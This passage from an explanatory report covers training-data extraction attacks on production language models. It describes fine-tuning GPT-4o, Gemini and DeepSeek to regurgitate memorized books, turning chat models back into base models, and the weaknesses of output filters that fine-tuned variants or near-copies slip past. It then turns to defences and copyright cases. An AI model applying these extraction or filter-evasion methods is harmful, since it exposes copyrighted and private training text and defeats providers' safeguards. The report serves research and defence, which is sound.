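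Fine-tuning on Woolf worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, which Liu and Mireshghallah call near-zero extraction in the conference abstract. The task was the same as with Woolf and Murakami, so learning to write a story from a summary was not enough to recover the memorized text. This counts against the idea that any fine-tuning in the right format restores the base model's behavior.

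Liu and Mireshghallah conclude that fine-tuning works by restoring the model's access to text from its pre-training. They cite Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang, who found that mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning revives earlier knowledge even when the new task is unrelated.

Their control does not quite prove this, because Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in more than their presence in the training data. They are also literary prose by a human writer. Perhaps the models only had to learn to write like a published novelist, and they learned the wrong style from the simple machine-written stories. Fine-tuning on recent human fiction that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations. The comparison also used only one test book.

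The outputs offer some further support for stored associations. Of the copied passages over 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. These passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt. A model that recalls text by its subject would make this kind of mistake.

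#### Did the text come from whole books?

The three models reproduced largely the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their developers used similar training data. Liu and Mireshghallah searched two web collections, totaling over 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages from each book. They found no exact match for about 61% of the passages, which they take as a sign that the developers trained on complete books, probably from pirate libraries.

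That figure fell to 26% when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, so more than half of the apparent gaps came from details such as the shape of a quotation mark. The exact search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AuxDataset has the same weakness.

### Base, chat and fine-tuned versions of later models

The experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek show that fine-tuning recovers memorized text, but not how the result compares with the base model. Liu and Mireshghallah made that comparison with Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger successor to LLaMA-2 that Meta also released in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model, which produced passages of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned model, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and the bottom of that range is no better than chance. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to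 between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although all the fine-tuning was in English.

This looks like a much fuller recovery than the one in LLaMA-2, where the largest model regained only about a third of its base model's rate, but the two measures differ. Coverage counts a passage in full even if it appears in only one of 100 outputs, while the memorized-token rate depends on how often such passages appear. Fine-tuning could make most of the stored text reachable again and still leave the model less likely to produce it than the base model was. The choice of prompts also matters, since a detailed summary points to a particular passage, unlike five random tokens from Wikipedia.

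The more direct approach of turning a chat model back into a text-completing one has also worked on a later OpenAI model. In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris did this with gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released that month without a base version. The converted model reproduced three of the six book excerpts he tried. This shows that gpt-oss-20b had memorized passages from books, but six excerpts are far too few to estimate how common such memorization is.

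## What could prevent it, and what have providers done?

A provider can block outputs that contain memorized text, restrict who may fine-tune its models, or train the models to memorize less. The first two measures don't change the weights, so the text remains in the model and could still be extracted another way.

### Filters on the output

An output filter stops a model's answer when it matches a text on a protected list. OpenAI seems to have used one for gpt-3.5-turbo. Nasr and colleagues found that when the model began to reproduce an article named in The New York Times's lawsuit, its answer broke off after a few tokens. The filter also worked on fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, because it is separate from the model. But the fine-tuned gpt-4 had no such filter, so a filter helps only if the provider applies it to every version it serves.

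Google has a filter that blocks some of the text Gemini recites. When Liu and Mireshghallah fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Pro, it often returned an empty response instead of a passage, with the stop reason "RECITATION", a book's title and the positions where the match began and ended. This happened with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games*, *Sapiens* and several other books. The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, but a lot of text still got through. Passages of 50 words or more covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*, compared with 24.1% for GPT-4o. With 100 outputs per excerpt, a passage could still get out if the filter missed only a few of them.

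Liu and Mireshghallah infer from these messages that Google keeps copies of the books in the systems that run the model. But Google may keep only fingerprints (short codes computed from each passage), which would be enough to recognize a match.

Exact matching misses any copy with a small difference. In the web search by Liu and Mireshghallah, it missed about 90% of the recovered passages of more than 150 words, compared with about 13% when they ignored capitalization and punctuation. A filter using exact matches with the same web text would have let most of these passages through. A filter can easily ignore punctuation, but a model can also change a word or drop a clause. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) showed that models often memorize documents approximately. Looser matching would catch more of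 these copies, but it would also stop more harmless answers, because unrelated texts share short phrases and people have good reasons to ask for a quotation or a software licence.

A filter also needs a list of texts to protect. A publisher can supply its articles, but nobody is likely to have listed a private letter that ended up on the web. A provider, unlike outside researchers, could use its entire training set as the list. But each blocked answer would then suggest to the user that the text was in the training data, and that fact may itself be sensitive.

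### Access to fine-tuning

Screening the examples that customers upload would do little to stop the fine-tuning attack, since the examples can be ordinary documents. Nasr and colleagues doubted that a provider could easily patch the vulnerability without significant changes to fine-tuning APIs. A provider could test each fine-tuned model for memorized text before the customer can use it, but the test would have to recognize that text, so it would have the same weaknesses as an output filter.

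OpenAI is making a much larger change by closing self-serve fine-tuning altogether. The table shows the closure dates from OpenAI's documentation, along with the shutdown dates of the models concerned.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
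| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4 and their fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown of the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and their fine-tuned versions |

The October date comes from the August version of OpenAI's documentation, which also lists September 28 as the shutdown date for an older snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. By November 18, the list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any version of gpt-3.5-turbo, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule.

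Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which will be soon. In July 2026, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* listed the models that customers could still fine-tune, all of which were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If the list is complete, a model fine-tuned on the last possible day will work for about a week, unless the customer arranges dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

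OpenAI says it is retiring older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. It gives no reason for closing fine-tuning. In another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. OpenAI does not mention training data extraction in its notices, and there is no evidence that the attack led to the closure.

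The closure will keep ordinary customers from repeating these experiments on OpenAI's hosted models, but it does not affect other companies. Liu and Mireshghallah fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Pro through Google's API and DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab. Anyone with enough computing power can also fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. *Extracting books from production language models* showed that book text can also be recovered from commercial models without fine-tuning.

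### Training that leaves less to recover

Fine-tuning can bring back only what the weights still hold. Of the defenses discussed here, only changes to training reduce that amount.

Making a finished model forget a text is less reliable, because a little fine-tuning may undo the forgetting. This largely happened with Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2 model.

#### Fewer copies and fewer passes

Models tend to memorize text that they see often, so one measure is to remove duplicates from the training data. Duplicates are easy to introduce by accident. Dolma and RedPajama, two of the collections in AuxDataset, each contain a full copy of C4, another web dataset, so a developer who merged them without checking would train on all of C4 twice.

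Removing duplicate documents is not enough, because the same passage can appear in many different documents. Near-copies matter too. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained models after deleting sequences from the training data, and the models could still complete many of those sequences until the filter also removed partial overlaps.

Even a text with no duplicates is repeated in training if the developer makes several passes over the dataset. Nasr and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on subsets of C4 and found that more passes made a larger share of the training data extractable. Models of the same size were trained on about the same total amount of text, but some went through a large subset once and others went through a small one up to 44 times. The extractable share was similar for models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters.

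This test does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the models trained for more passes also had smaller datasets. Even if every model memorized the same amount of text, that text would be a larger share of a smaller dataset. Still, the share matters to someone whose document is in the data, because it indicates how likely that document is to be recovered.

Good text is limited, so companies that train a model for a long time have to reuse it, and making fewer passes would mean training for less time. Long training is useful because it can make a small model match a larger one while being cheaper to run. Nasr and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, which does better after 2 trillion tokens than the 13-billion version after 1 trillion. But better models do not necessarily memorize more. Across the open models in the study, the researchers found no clear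 relation between how much text they could extract and the scores on six standard benchmarks.

#### Differentially private training

Removing duplicates and reducing passes make memorization less likely, but they guarantee nothing about a particular document. Differentially private training does provide a guarantee. Suppose a developer could train on a dataset D, or on D′, which is the same except that one example is missing. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many different models. The training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

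P(the model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model trained on D′ is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one example can affect the result. If a model trained without a certain letter would almost never write that letter out, a model trained with it will almost never do so either. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise to every update.

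The guarantee also holds after fine-tuning. An attacker who has only the finished model cannot learn more about a training example than the bound allows, however they process the model.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter Google model that was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It used the same training data mixture as Google's Gemma 2 models. Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, and the VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The pre-training data, which is what the fine-tuning attack recovers, remains at risk.

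This protection makes models less capable. Noise makes training less efficient, and limiting the influence of each example makes it harder for the model to learn facts that appear in only a few documents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as another drawback of privacy. Models trained this way also remain small; Llama-3.1-405B has about 400 times as many parameters as VaultGemma.

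The guarantee also weakens when a text appears more than once. For k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ignoring δ, one copy can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, while ten copies could make it up to about 22,000 times as likely. Differential privacy therefore protects a letter that appears once much better than a best-seller that thousands of websites quote, so developers who use it still need to remove duplicates.

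### Testing more than the chat model

A developer can judge these measures only by testing for memorization, and tests on the chat model alone can miss nearly all of it. The researchers behind the attack therefore advise companies to also test the base model, and then the complete product with its filters.

Memorized text remains in the weights after alignment, so testing the base model shows how much could come out if alignment fails. This answers the objection that a base model's faults are weak evidence about the product because alignment is meant to correct them. A base model may, for example, write hate speech when the chat model does not. A provider that offers fine-tuning also has reason to test fine-tuned versions, because gpt-3.5-turbo produced more memorized text after fine-tuning than the instruct model did.

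Developers can test for memorization far more thoroughly than outsiders. They have the training data, so they can prompt a model with the beginnings of real training documents and check whether it reproduces the rest. Outsiders usually cannot test the base model unless the company releases it. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to train or deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses without "extreme safeguards".

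### What depends on it in copyright law

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of numbers that software interprets. Google has told regulators something similar. Liu, Mireshghallah and their co-authors, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results contradict these claims.

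If a model can write 400 words of a novel from a plot summary, its weights must hold those words in some form, even though the weights are numbers. A compressed file also stores text as numbers. This does not show that the model holds most of its training data.

Whether a model stores copies of its training data can determine where its developer is liable. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court found no infringement on the ground that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. Liu and Mireshghallah argue that proof of stored copies could expose a developer to claims wherever it distributes a model, even if it trained the model in a country that allows such training.

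#### Fair use and the missing outputs

In the United States, the main dispute is about fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use has a new purpose, how much of the work the defendant copied and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

Two rulings from June 2025 favoured AI companies on training. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative because it served a very different purpose from the books. The writers suing Meta therefore needed strong evidence of market harm, but the record contained none, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

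Liu and Mireshghallah argue that both rulings depended heavily on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. With such evidence, authors could argue that a model's output replaces their books. Liu and Mireshghallah compare this with the Google Books case, where the judges accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because its security kept people from reading the full copies. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, when it wrote that effective safeguards against copied output would make the amount copied in training count less against the developer.

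Others would give results like these less weight. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". Anthropic makes a related argument in a lawsuit by music publishers, that users, not the company, cause Claude to output lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers reply that these outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

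By Sag's standard, the fine-tuning experiments are mixed evidence. Someone who fine-tunes a model on strings already extracted from it is clearly trying to extract more. The plot-summary task is more realistic, and a novelist using a writing tool built this way could receive another writer's sentences without knowing it. But recovering most of a book this way took around 30,000 outputs and a copy of the book to check them against. Few people would do that to avoid buying the book, so the results are stronger evidence of accidental copying than of lost sales.

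#### Rulings and pending cases in 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial material. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

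The New York Times's lawsuit is now part of a group of cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September, the parties asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argue their models learn from works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers say that unlicensed copying has created competing products. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, but he has not yet ruled on fair use.

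Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government supports OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) opposes OpenAI, arguing that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party, thinks the training was probably fair use. It takes a different view of ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, which does not depend on memorization.

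At an October hearing in the music publishers' case, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.
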